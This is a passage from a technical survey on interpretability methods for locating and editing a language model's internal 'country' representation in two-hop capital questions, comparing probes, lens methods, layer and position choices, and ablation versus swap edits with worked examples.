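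A probe's weights can be good for telling countries apart but bad for editing. Suppose one coordinate of the state contains the France signal plus the length of the prompt, and a second contains only the length. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel out the length. Adding its weights to a state would therefore also lower the second coordinate, changing information about length that is unrelated to France. If French prompts are the same length as the others on average, the difference of means points along the first coordinate alone, so adding it would leave the second unchanged.

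More generally, if the states in both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the ideal weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. The cancelling comes from the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ and improves classification, but the resulting direction may not match how the state changes when the country changes.

The probe's extra complexity may not improve the reading. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how 11 models represent whether an answer is correct. Once they had reduced the states to between two and eight dimensions, checking which class mean a state was closer to worked about as well as a trained probe. In GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy score that the full dataset gave. Correctness is a different kind of concept from a country, but the result suggests a few dozen varied prompts per country might be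 a reasonable start.

The same study shows that a direction can depend heavily on its training prompts. Probes trained on one question-answering dataset scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. This is another reason to mix the question types when building the direction for the capital test.

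### Learning a subspace from the edits themselves

A country might not fit in a single direction. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a subspace of $k$ dimensions by trying edits and keeping what works. It learns a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular and of length one. For a pair of prompts such as the Lyon and Milan ones, it replaces the part of the Lyon state that lies in this subspace with the same part of the Milan state:

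$$\tilde h = h_{\text{Lyon}} + RR^{\top}\,(h_{\text{Milan}}-h_{\text{Lyon}}).$$

The model then continues from $\tilde h$. Training adjusts $R$ across many such pairs so that the model gives the second prompt's answer ("Rome" in this example) as often as possible.

DAS therefore optimizes for the same result that the swap test is supposed to check. Any subspace that produces "Rome" satisfies this objective, whether it contains the country, the city's name or the capital itself. At the last token of the prompt in a late layer, DAS will most likely find the capital, because the model has already computed its answer there. A large $k$ makes this problem worse. When $k$ equals $d$, the edit replaces the whole state, so we learn nothing about the country from its success.

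A DAS subspace is informative when it works on questions it was not trained on. If researchers train it only on capitals and the Milan replacement also makes the model answer "Italian" to a question about language, the subspace probably contains the country. DAS can also indicate how many dimensions a concept needs. Cho and colleagues used it to estimate that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect of correctness. Their other two causal methods could not provide such an estimate. Countries may need more dimensions, because 25 countries can differ from their average in up to 24 independent directions.

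### How the directions compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens on six sets of prompts, including two-hop questions, arithmetic and rhyming couplets, where the intermediates were known. They counted an intermediate as recovered if it ranked among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break and so gave no hint of the intermediate.

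The gap was wider when they edited the model. On the two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. They measured the change by KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. Swapping J-lens directions also produced the predicted new answer substantially more often than swapping directions from the other two lenses on all three Claude models they tested.

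The swap result is stronger evidence than the removal result. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on output, so we would expect removing one to change the output a lot. KL divergence also counts any change in the output, including changes that come only from damaging the model.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens and logit lens directions for the same token were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 by 58% of the way through the model and approached 1 in the last few layers, so the choice between them hardly matters for edits in late layers.

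Results on small open models are more mixed. *JLence* used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, while the logit lens did so only at layer 31. But the J-lens also ranked "France" just behind "Paris" from layer 25 to layer 40, so the intermediate concept and the answer overlapped instead of appearing in a clear order. This overlap makes it risky to assume that the J-lens's France direction is free of "Paris".

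*JLence* also checked how often each lens's top token matched the model's final output. In the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens did at least as well as the J-lens. At layer 19 of a 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens matched the output 11% of the time and the logit lens 3%. This match rate is a poor basis for choosing a lens to find intermediate concepts, because a lens that reads out the final answer instead of those concepts will score well. In Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the output and the J-lens was the worst.

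Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) included probes in an earlier comparison, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They edited four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, while the models responded to open-ended prompts such as "My favorite color is". The logit lens was generally the best at getting a chosen concept into the text. It beat probes and steering vectors, which are typically differences of means, and the researchers suspect that both had learned spurious correlations. But this task favours the logit lens, because success meant mentioning the concept, and a direction that promotes a word will do that. In the Lyon test, by contrast, the edit should produce "Rome" without the model writing "Italy".

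No single comparison covers every method on the same two-hop questions, so there is a good case for using two directions with different weaknesses, such as the J-lens and a difference of means from varied prompts. The J-lens direction could pick up whatever leads the model to write "France", and the difference of means could pick up anything else the French prompts happen to share. If both swaps turn "Paris" into "Rome", a flaw in one method is less likely to explain the result. The two methods aren't fully independent, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of a mean-based direction that J-lens vectors could reconstruct accounted for most of its effect in swaps.

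### Countries with longer names

The lenses described so far provide one direction per token, so they have no single direction for names that span several tokens, such as New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Adding or averaging the directions for the separate tokens is a poor substitute because, as Gong and colleagues point out, it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. A difference of means avoids the problem because its labels can be any length.

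Gurnee and colleagues built a more general version called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with the word but never used it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its states at the last token to get a mean $\mu_w$ for each word $w$. They then centred the means and whitened them, which scales down the directions in which states vary a lot anyway:

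$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Apart from $\lambda$, the direction has the same form as the ideal probe weights above. In effect, it separates contexts where the model is about to write the word from those where it is not.

The template direction is also linked to the J-lens. If the model's states followed a Gaussian distribution, then by Stein's lemma the template direction would approximate the average gradient of the word's probability, which is close to what the J-lens measures. Real states are far from Gaussian, as Ostrow and colleagues stress in criticizing a similar argument, so the lemma motivates this link but doesn't guarantee it.

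The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got sharply worse as concepts got longer. In one example, the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", could not.

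However, because the passages are chosen for what comes next, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. A few words also rank highly in many irrelevant texts, so the researchers filtered them out. Finding each direction takes a few hundred runs of the model, which is manageable for a list of countries but takes a lot of compute for a whole vocabulary.

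Concept Lens, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, avoids a fixed list. It works in two steps. First, an existing lens supplies likely first tokens, such as "black", and the model completes them into candidates such as "black hole". Second, the method derives a direction for each candidate $C$ and scores it against the state. To get the direction, it inserts the candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with an unrelated fact. It averages the states $h_t$ over that continuation, after subtracting the usual state $\mu_t$ at each position:

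$$v_C=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl(h_t(C)-\mu_t\bigr).$$

The researchers choose the weights $\alpha_t$ to make the results for single-token words agree with the J-lens, so Concept Lens inherits some of the J-lens's biases. To use the direction at another layer, they look for a vector there whose effect through the J-lens is as similar as possible to that of the original direction.

The directions were tested on 500 words that are normally single tokens, each split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The direction derived from the two pieces was closest to the J-lens direction for the original word in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 67% when the J-lens directions of the pieces were averaged.

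They then tested the whole method on 2,400 two-hop prompts in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had an unstated intermediate of two to four tokens. The score, Rank@10, is the share of prompts for which the intermediate ranked in the top ten at any of the middle layers examined:

| Method | Finding and ranking the concept | Ranking it when already among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
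| Concept Lens with J-lens | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens | 21.7% | 74.0% |

The second column is more relevant to a swap test, because a researcher who edits the concept New Zealand already knows its name. The template lens trails by much less in that column. Its low score in the first column comes largely from its word list, which contained only 26% of the intermediates even after the researchers tripled its length. The R-lens's advantage over the J-lens also almost disappears in the second column, so it seems to come mainly from suggesting better first tokens. Swaps along the Concept Lens directions also redirected answers, far more often than swaps along random directions.

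The fixed text in Concept Lens includes an unrelated fact, "The capital of France is Paris," which could interfere with the capital test. Subtracting the usual state removes what this sentence contributes to all candidates alike, but it can't remove an interaction between the sentence and a candidate that is a country. It would be safer to use a sentence about something else and refit the weights.

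## Choosing the layer and token position

Editing a good France direction can still have no effect if the edit is made at the wrong layer or token position. In the Lyon prompt, what the model computes at "Lyon" has to reach the last token before it can affect the answer. Once attention has copied that information across, editing France at the city's token is too late. An edit at the last token can also fail if it is made in too early a layer, because attention may still bring in information derived from "Lyon", which the model will use to answer.

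The effect is very sharp in small networks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that have to close nested brackets correctly, which means looking up the most recently opened one. Patching the state at the closing position recovered essentially none of the right answers just before the attention step that does the lookup, and all of them just after it. Information seems to move between positions more gradually in language models. *For What Reason?* (2026) patched states between sentences joined by "so" and by "yet". Patches to the attention output at the joining word affected the model's choice in early to middle layers, and patches at the final token did so in later middle layers.

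### When the model works out each hop

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) give the standard account of this handover for two-hop questions in *Hopping Too Late*. They used a readout called Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a second prompt that gets the model to describe what the state represents. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they looked for John Lennon at the word "Imagine" and for Yoko Ono at the last token.

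In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge appeared at the first position in 46% of correctly answered questions, first showing up at layer 9 on average. The answer appeared at the last token in 74%, first showing up at layer 13 or 14. A test that blocked attention from the first position to the last over seven layers at a time, combined with two readout checks, detected information moving between the positions in 78% of cases, at layer 10 on average.

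If the bridge appears only in a late layer, the remaining layers may be unable to look up the second fact. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the model from there. This corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. They counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures are an upper bound for any method of choosing layers.

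Later work supports this order for two-hop questions but not for longer chains. In the eight-layer model that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts, the bridge was strongly readable by layer 5, and the answer's probability rose only after that. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues also used Patchscopes and found the same order for two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B. With four hops, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge was readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts early and selects among them later. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) complicates the two-hop case too, because on two sets of questions it found a direct dependency between the subject and the answer whenever the model answered correctly.

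Most of this evidence shows when a concept becomes readable, not when the model uses it, so researchers need interventions to choose where to edit.

### Mapping where a patch moves the answer

A whole-state patch replaces the entire residual-stream vector at one layer and position with the vector from another prompt. To patch Milan into the Lyon prompt after layer $\ell$, researchers set

$$h_{\ell,t}^{\text{Lyon}} \leftarrow h_{\ell,t'}^{\text{Milan}},$$

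where $t$ and $t'$ are the last tokens of the two city names. They let the model continue and check whether it now answers "Rome". Repeating this at each layer and position gives a map. No country direction is involved, so a poor direction can't be the reason for a failure. If replacing everything at some position has no effect, swapping one part of the state there is unlikely to have one either.

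Merin made such a map for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, using pairs of cities in different countries. The table shows how often the patch changed the answer to the other country's capital, and how often a simple readout, which picks the country with the closest average state, identified the country correctly.

| After layer | Patch at the city's last token | Patch at the prompt's last token | Country readable at the city | Country readable at the prompt's last token |
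|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 |

Patching the whole state at the city's token works about as well after layer 4 as after layer 12, even though the country is much harder to read at layer 4. This is because the patch also replaces the city, so later layers can compute Italy from "Milan". A France-to-Italy swap at layer 4 might therefore fail only because the model hasn't finished computing the country. By layer 8 the country is readable and the patch still works, and Merin chose layers 8, 12 and 16 for the later test of the country's own subspace.

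The prompt's last token after layer 24 has the highest value in the map, 1.00, but it is a bad place to test the country because the state there already contains the answer. The patch just replaces "Paris" with "Rome". A search for the largest effect can easily end up at such a place. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies arithmetic in text and images, found that probes could decode the result at earlier positions, but interventions had their strongest effect in a late layer at the prompt's final position. That location is suitable for studying a result but not for studying an intermediate step.

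Merin also replaced the state of the city's name with that of a country's name. Between layers 4 and 16, this changed the answer to that country's capital in 96 to 100% of prompts. A direct link from Milan to Rome can't explain this, because the patched state didn't come from a city. The later layers can evidently produce a capital from a country alone, though this doesn't show that they do so when the state comes from "Lyon".

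City names can have different numbers of tokens, so $t$ and $t'$ may differ and are easy to mix up. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that the released code of CausalGym, a benchmark for comparing intervention methods, passed the positions for the two sentences in swapped order. This made no difference on ten tasks, but on 19 others it gave the wrong position for 12% to 100% of the training pairs. The mistake explained why some methods, including the difference of means, had lower published scores on these tasks. Printing the token at each edited position for a few prompts would reveal the mistake.

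### A country that is readable but unused

From layer 12, the country can be read almost perfectly at the prompt's last token, yet patching that token has almost no effect on the answers through layer 20. Patching works at the city's token, so the method isn't at fault. Later layers probably didn't just undo a single edit either, because replacing the last token's whole state at layers 8, 12 and 16 together also changed none of the answers.

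The information the answer depends on seems to reach the last token between layers 20 and 24. The map doesn't show whether it arrives as "France" or as "Paris". In Biran and colleagues' account, the bridge moves to the last token, and the model looks up the capital there. But Qwen2.5-7B could also look up the capital at the city's token and then move it to the last token.

Merin found a similar pattern in two-step arithmetic. When the model answered directly, a probe at the last prompt token identified the intermediate result with 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Replacing the entire state there did not change the answer. Studies of this kind often probe the last token, so a researcher could easily find "France" there, swap it, see no effect and conclude that the model doesn't use the country. With the map, the researcher would conclude only that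 the model doesn't use the country at that position.

### One layer or a band of layers

Later layers can restore what an edit at a single layer removed. Attention may copy the country again from another position, or a later MLP may recompute it from what the edit left behind. Merin saw an extreme case in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers four times in a loop. Replacing the part of the state that represents the answer after only the first loop produced the other prompt's answer digit in 0.9% of pairs, compared with 91% when it was replaced after each of the first three loops.

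Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, repeated their swaps over eight layers. They told models something false, either confidently (the grass is "definitely purple") or as an "unverified rumor", and then asked about it (what colour is the grass?). The models followed the confident version much more often. Exchanging the amount of an "authority" direction between the two versions closed 30 to 68% of this gap, depending on the model, while matched controls closed almost none. The measure adds the effect of the swap on the confident version to its effect on the rumor version, so a complete reversal would score 200%.

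They also edited one layer at a time, applying a direction learned from facts about states to facts about countries, and vice versa. The direction separated high from low authority almost perfectly, but editing it at the best of 28 layers changed the models' choices by less than 4 percentage points, compared with natural gaps of 45 and 49 points. The effect may be weak partly because the direction was reused on a different task. A single layer can be enough if the edit is strong. On the colour questions, adding four times the natural difference at one layer raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14% to 76%.

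If a swap is repeated at several layers and each one exchanges the current amounts of France and Italy, the second swap may put France back. Shih and colleagues avoid this by taking the amounts from unedited runs and setting them again at each layer.

Swapping across a band of layers makes the edit harder for the model to undo, but if the swap works, we learn less about where the model uses the country. It makes sense to swap across the band first, then at single layers to see how much of the effect remains.

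### One position or all of them

In their two-hop tests, Gurnee and colleagues swap the concept at every token position, so they don't have to find the right position first. Swapping everywhere also prevents the model from using an unedited representation of France from elsewhere in the prompt. But the edit also reaches words that should stay the same, and may alter mentions of France in worked examples at the start of the prompt.

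Gong and colleagues use a more limited edit. They remove the original concept from the last 12 positions of the prompt and add the new one only at the final positions, one for each token in its name. They keep the layers and positions fixed across all versions of the edit. In Merin's prompt, the last 12 positions include the city, so the removal would cover it. But judging by the map, adding Italy only at the last token would probably have little effect in Qwen2.5-7B before layer 20.

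Testing positions one at a time can miss information that is spread across several of them. Merin therefore recommends simultaneously replacing all the positions between the inputs and the answer before concluding that nothing there matters. In the arithmetic task, replacing five such positions at every layer moved the answer in about 8% of pairs, and the equals sign alone accounted for most of that effect. Replacing the token of the number that differed between the two prompts moved the answer in nearly 100% of pairs, so the five positions carried at most a weak signal.

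### The band used with the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues work mainly in the layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, which they call the workspace. They first compared how the J-lens directions are arranged at different layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short one at the end.

Several other measurements put the boundaries in similar places. Near the start of the middle block, the lens's scores begin to concentrate on a few tokens, and the same token begins to rank first across neighbouring positions. The J-lens directions also spread out over many more dimensions. Near the end of the block, the lens suddenly becomes much better at predicting the model's next token, which suggests its directions now mainly represent the word the model is about to write.

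Because all these measurements depend on the J-lens, the researchers also ran a test that doesn't use it. They ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two country names, made by mixing the names' input vectors in varying proportions. They measured where the model's state lay on the line between the states for the two pure names. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to the state for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

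This is good evidence that something changes at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain a usable representation of the country, as the R-lens results suggest. The percentages may not apply to other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they would correspond to roughly layers 11 to 26. That band leaves out layer 8, where Merin's patches already worked, and includes layer 24, where the last token already contains the answer. Swaps of the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the first part of the band is safer for testing mediation.

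The same direction can even serve different functions at different depths within the band. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre ...". They asked Sonnet 4.5 either to name the country described or to name a country the sentence was not describing. They kept 63 items, covering countries and other categories, on which the model did both reliably. They then removed the implied concept's J-lens direction at different depths.

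Removing the concept's direction between 38% and 54% of the model's depth barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the concept about five times as often. An equally large edit to another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% made the model less likely to produce the concept, whether it was told to name it or avoid it. So the late direction seems to make the model output a country's name, such as "France", while the early one seems to help it keep track of which country to avoid. Removing only the early direction and testing only naming would have shown almost no effect. Later layers may have restored the concept, or naming may not need the early representation.

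### Choosing on separate prompts

A 13-token prompt in a 28-layer model has 364 combinations of layer and position, and the one that scores best will look better than it is. Suppose an edit works 10% of the time at every layer, and researchers try it on 20 prompts at each of 28 layers. If the results were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one layer would show a success rate of 25% or more. Using the same prompts at every layer makes the results less independent, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

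The map should therefore come from prompts that the final test doesn't use, ideally about different countries. If the two sets differ only in their cities, a layer that happens to work well for France would score well in both. The map should also include layers and positions where the patch fails, because a patch that worked equally well everywhere would suggest a bug. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran this check at every layer and found that patches never redirected the output at layers 0 to 2. At the best layer, they redirected it 92 to 98% of the time in models with more than 160 million parameters.

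Merin chose the layers and positions using only whole-state patches and readouts, and registered the test before editing the country's subspace, so the choice could not favour places where that edit succeeded. Shih and colleagues chose their layers once, in Qwen2.5-7B, and used the same relative depths in the other models. This prevented them from picking the best layers for each model, but it may understate the effect in models where those depths fit poorly. Their swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, and some of that decline could come from the choice of layers.

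## Removing or swapping the direction

After choosing a layer and position, researchers must decide how to edit the state there. They can remove a country's direction, set it to an average value, add a second country's direction, exchange the two, or copy part of the state from another prompt. These edits can produce quite different states because the directions for two countries usually overlap.

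This example uses a state with only three numbers. Let the source direction, France, be $v_s=(1,0,0)$ and the target direction, China, be $v_t=(0.6,0.8,0)$. Both have length one, and their inner product, 0.6, measures their overlap. The Lyon prompt gives the state $h=(3,0.4,2)$, where the last number represents everything unrelated to either country. A partner prompt about the Chinese city of Wuhan gives the state $(2,2,-1)$.

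| Edit to the Lyon state | Result | Inner product with France | Inner product with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.4, 2) | 3 | 2.12 |
| Project France out | (0, 0.4, 2) | 0 | 0.32 |
| Set France to an average of 2 | (2, 0.4, 2) | 2 | 1.52 |
| Add two units of China | (4.2, 2, 2) | 4.2 | 4.12 |
| Swap France and China | (2.12, 2.16, 2) | 2.12 | 3 |
| Clamp both to the Wuhan state | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2.8 |

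### Removing, averaging and adding

The simplest ablation projects the direction out of the state:

$$h' = h-(v_s^{\top}h)\,v_s.$$

The formula assumes that $v_s$ has length one. In the example, it subtracts three units of the France direction and leaves $(0,0.4,2)$. This also reduces the inner product with the China direction from 2.12 to 0.32, because most of that product came from the overlap between the two directions. If the overlap represents something that all countries share, the edit also removes it, and the model may no longer have a clear sign that the prompt is about a country.

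Zero is also an odd amount of France for this kind of prompt. The Wuhan state has an inner product of 2 with the France direction even though it is about China. A less extreme ablation sets the amount to its average $\bar a$ over many prompts:

$$h' = h-(v_s^{\top}h-\bar a)\,v_s.$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call averaging slightly more principled than zeroing, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. The average should come from similar prompts about many countries, because an average over ordinary text could be close to zero and have the same problem.

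Adding a vector, often called steering, is simpler still:

$$h' = h+\alpha v_t.$$

Adding the China direction with a strength of $\alpha=2$ raises the inner product with China by 2, but because the two directions overlap, it also raises the one with France from 3 to 4.2. The edit therefore strengthens the original country instead of removing it. Because the edit has the same size everywhere, applying it at every token also adds China at positions that had nothing to do with a country.

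### The coordinate swap

The coordinate swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* handles the overlap explicitly. Put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$ and compute

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad V^{\dagger}=(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ that bring $c_sv_s+c_tv_t$ as close as possible to the state. For the Lyon state, $c_s=2.7$ and $c_t=0.5$, since $2.7\,(1,0,0)+0.5\,(0.6,0.8,0)=(3,0.4,0)$. The amount of the China direction in the state, 0.5, is therefore much smaller than the state's inner product with that direction, 2.12.

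The swap exchanges the two amounts, an operation written $\sigma$, and puts the result back:

$$h' = h+\alpha V(\sigma(c)-c).$$

At $\alpha=1$, the state has 0.5 of France and 2.7 of China, which gives $(2.12,2.16,2)$. Writing out the change shows that it has only one direction:

$$V(\sigma(c)-c)=(c_t-c_s)v_s+(c_s-c_t)v_t=-(c_s-c_t)(v_s-v_t).$$

The swap moves the state only along $v_s-v_t$, the difference between the France and China directions. In the example, it subtracts $2.2\times(0.4,-0.8,0)$. Because both directions have length one, the state's inner products with them add up to 5.12 before and after the swap, whereas projecting France out reduces their sum to 0.32. The swap also preserves the state's length. It therefore keeps what the two directions share, so the state should still contain evidence that the prompt is about a country.

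These properties depend on the two directions having equal lengths. If the China vector were twice as long, the same procedure would give $(3.49,4.32,2)$, a much larger edit. J-lens directions can differ in length, so it is safer to rescale both to length one before swapping.

The size of the edit also depends on the state, through $c_s-c_t$. At a token where neither country is present, the swap does almost nothing, which makes it safer than steering when researchers edit every position. But it does little wherever the model represents France only weakly. Gurnee and colleagues found that failed swaps were concentrated in such cases, especially with number words. They suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or that those directions may not match its working representation of them, but a failed swap is consistent with either explanation.

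When researchers repeat the swap at several layers, they can keep it from undoing itself by fixing the amounts in advance:

$$h' = h+V(\sigma(c^{*})-V^{\dagger}h),$$

where $c^{*}$ holds the amounts from the unedited run at the same layer and position. After the first edit, this changes the state only if the amounts have drifted from their swapped values.

### The subspace clamp

A subspace clamp copies part of the state from another prompt. It is the edit that distributed alignment search makes during training, but researchers can apply it to any subspace:

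$$h' = h+RR^{\top}(h_{\text{partner}}-h).$$

As before, the columns of $R$ span the chosen subspace. If that subspace is the plane containing France and China, the clamp changes the Lyon state to $(2,2,2)$. This state has 0.5 of France and 2.5 of China, the amounts the Wuhan prompt produced. The coordinate swap instead sets China to the strength France had. However, the clamp needs a partner prompt, and it copies everything in the subspace, which may include traces of "Wuhan" or "Beijing" if the subspace is large.

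A state may not be natural even if the amount copied into it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows this for states that form a round cluster. Suppose the cluster fills a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Copying the second coordinate of $(0,0.9)$ into $(0.9,0)$ gives $(0.9,0.9)$, which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that, for most cluster shapes, enough replacements of this kind will produce states outside the cluster. The exception is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

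Clamping internal values can also block one route by which a swap affects the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for the intermediate concepts in 90 two-hop prompts by averaging states, then split each direction into a part that J-lens vectors could reconstruct and a remainder. Swapping the reconstructed part redirected the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder again while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their values from the unedited run, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect evidently depended on later layers turning it into J-lens content.

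### What each edit asks

Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to produce its answer, while a swap tests whether the direction can change which answer the model gives. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate a similar distinction with logic gates. Disabling one of two components breaks a circuit that needs both (an AND gate) but changes nothing in a circuit where either is enough (an OR gate).

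If the model also has a direct link from Lyon to Paris, the Lyon prompt could behave like an OR gate, where either that link or the France direction is enough to produce "Paris". Ablating the France direction would then leave "Paris" as the answer, but swapping it for the China direction should at least raise Beijing's score.

Ablation interferes with every use of the direction, while a swap interferes only with uses that depend on which of the two countries is present. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between prompts that name Angela Merkel and Joe Biden can locate the components that respond to the difference between the leaders, but misses any that only register that the sentence is about a political leader. Similarly, a country swap won't show whether the model's answer depends on representing Lyon as being in some country.

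### Why ablation can mislead

Later parts of a model often compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They replaced one layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer.

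In the main example in "The Hydra Effect", ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, an ablation that removed two logits of direct support for "Paris" would lower its final score by 0.6 logits.

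The amount of repair also varies between prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families and found that later layers sometimes overcorrected, adding back more support than the ablation had removed. They traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons and part to the final normalization, which amplifies what remains when an ablation makes the state smaller. In the three-number example, projecting France out shrinks the state's length from 3.63 to 2.04, so normalization would make the unrelated third number 78% larger than before. The effect would be much smaller in a real state with thousands of dimensions.

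Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair can happen without a backup component switching on. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Many later components already opposed those neurons in the unedited model. As the researchers weakened the neurons' signal, this opposition weakened roughly in proportion, and with a strong enough edit it turned into support. Of the 81 later components they examined, 52 behaved this way, while 16 reinforced the signal.

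The studies disagree about the causes of this repair. Rushing and Nanda describe at least two mechanisms, while Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in their task. Either way, a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept of France. These experiments removed the outputs of layers, heads or neurons, and nobody has shown that removing a country direction triggers repair of the same size. But later components would read the altered state in the same way, so there is little reason to expect no repair.

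A large drop in performance can also mislead, because removing almost anything may damage the model. *JLence* removed a 40-dimensional subspace, built from J-lens directions, from layers 15 to 32 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Multi-step reasoning performance fell by 35.6%, but removing a random subspace of the same size reduced it by 31.8%. Without that comparison, the 35.6% drop would have looked like good evidence that reasoning depends on the J-lens directions.

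Gurnee and colleagues got a more selective result on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token position, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs in the unedited run. Without this exception, the ablation in a capital test might remove "Paris" along with "France". Over their widest range of layers, the ablation reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification, which general damage should also have hurt. The two experiments differ in model size and in how the directions were chosen, so it is unclear why only one was selective.

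### How strong to make the edit

Many of these edits change how much of a direction the state contains, so we can compare them by how far they push that amount. Ahmad and colleagues do this with a scale called the dose. If the amount is $a$ in the original prompt and $a'$ in its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta=a'-a$ the difference. Setting the amount to $x$ then corresponds to a dose of

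$$\lambda(x)=\frac{2(m-x)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the amount unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two prompts, and $-1$ sets it to the partner's amount. A dose below $-1$ moves it past the partner's amount.

An ordinary ablation can give a large dose on this scale, as the France direction shows. The inner product with France is 3 in the Lyon state and 2 in the Wuhan state, so $m=2.5$ and $\Delta=-1$. Projecting France out sets the inner product to 0, which is a dose of $-5$, five times as far past the midpoint as a real prompt about China goes. Setting the inner product to an average generally avoids this, but it can still give a large dose to pairs whose two inner products are close together.

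In the true/false task, the responses were close to linear for doses between 1 and $-1$. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three doses and predicted the responses at two others in that range, with a median error of 9% of each component's response range. Beyond $-1$, the responses levelled off. An extreme ablation may therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves under the smaller differences between real prompts.

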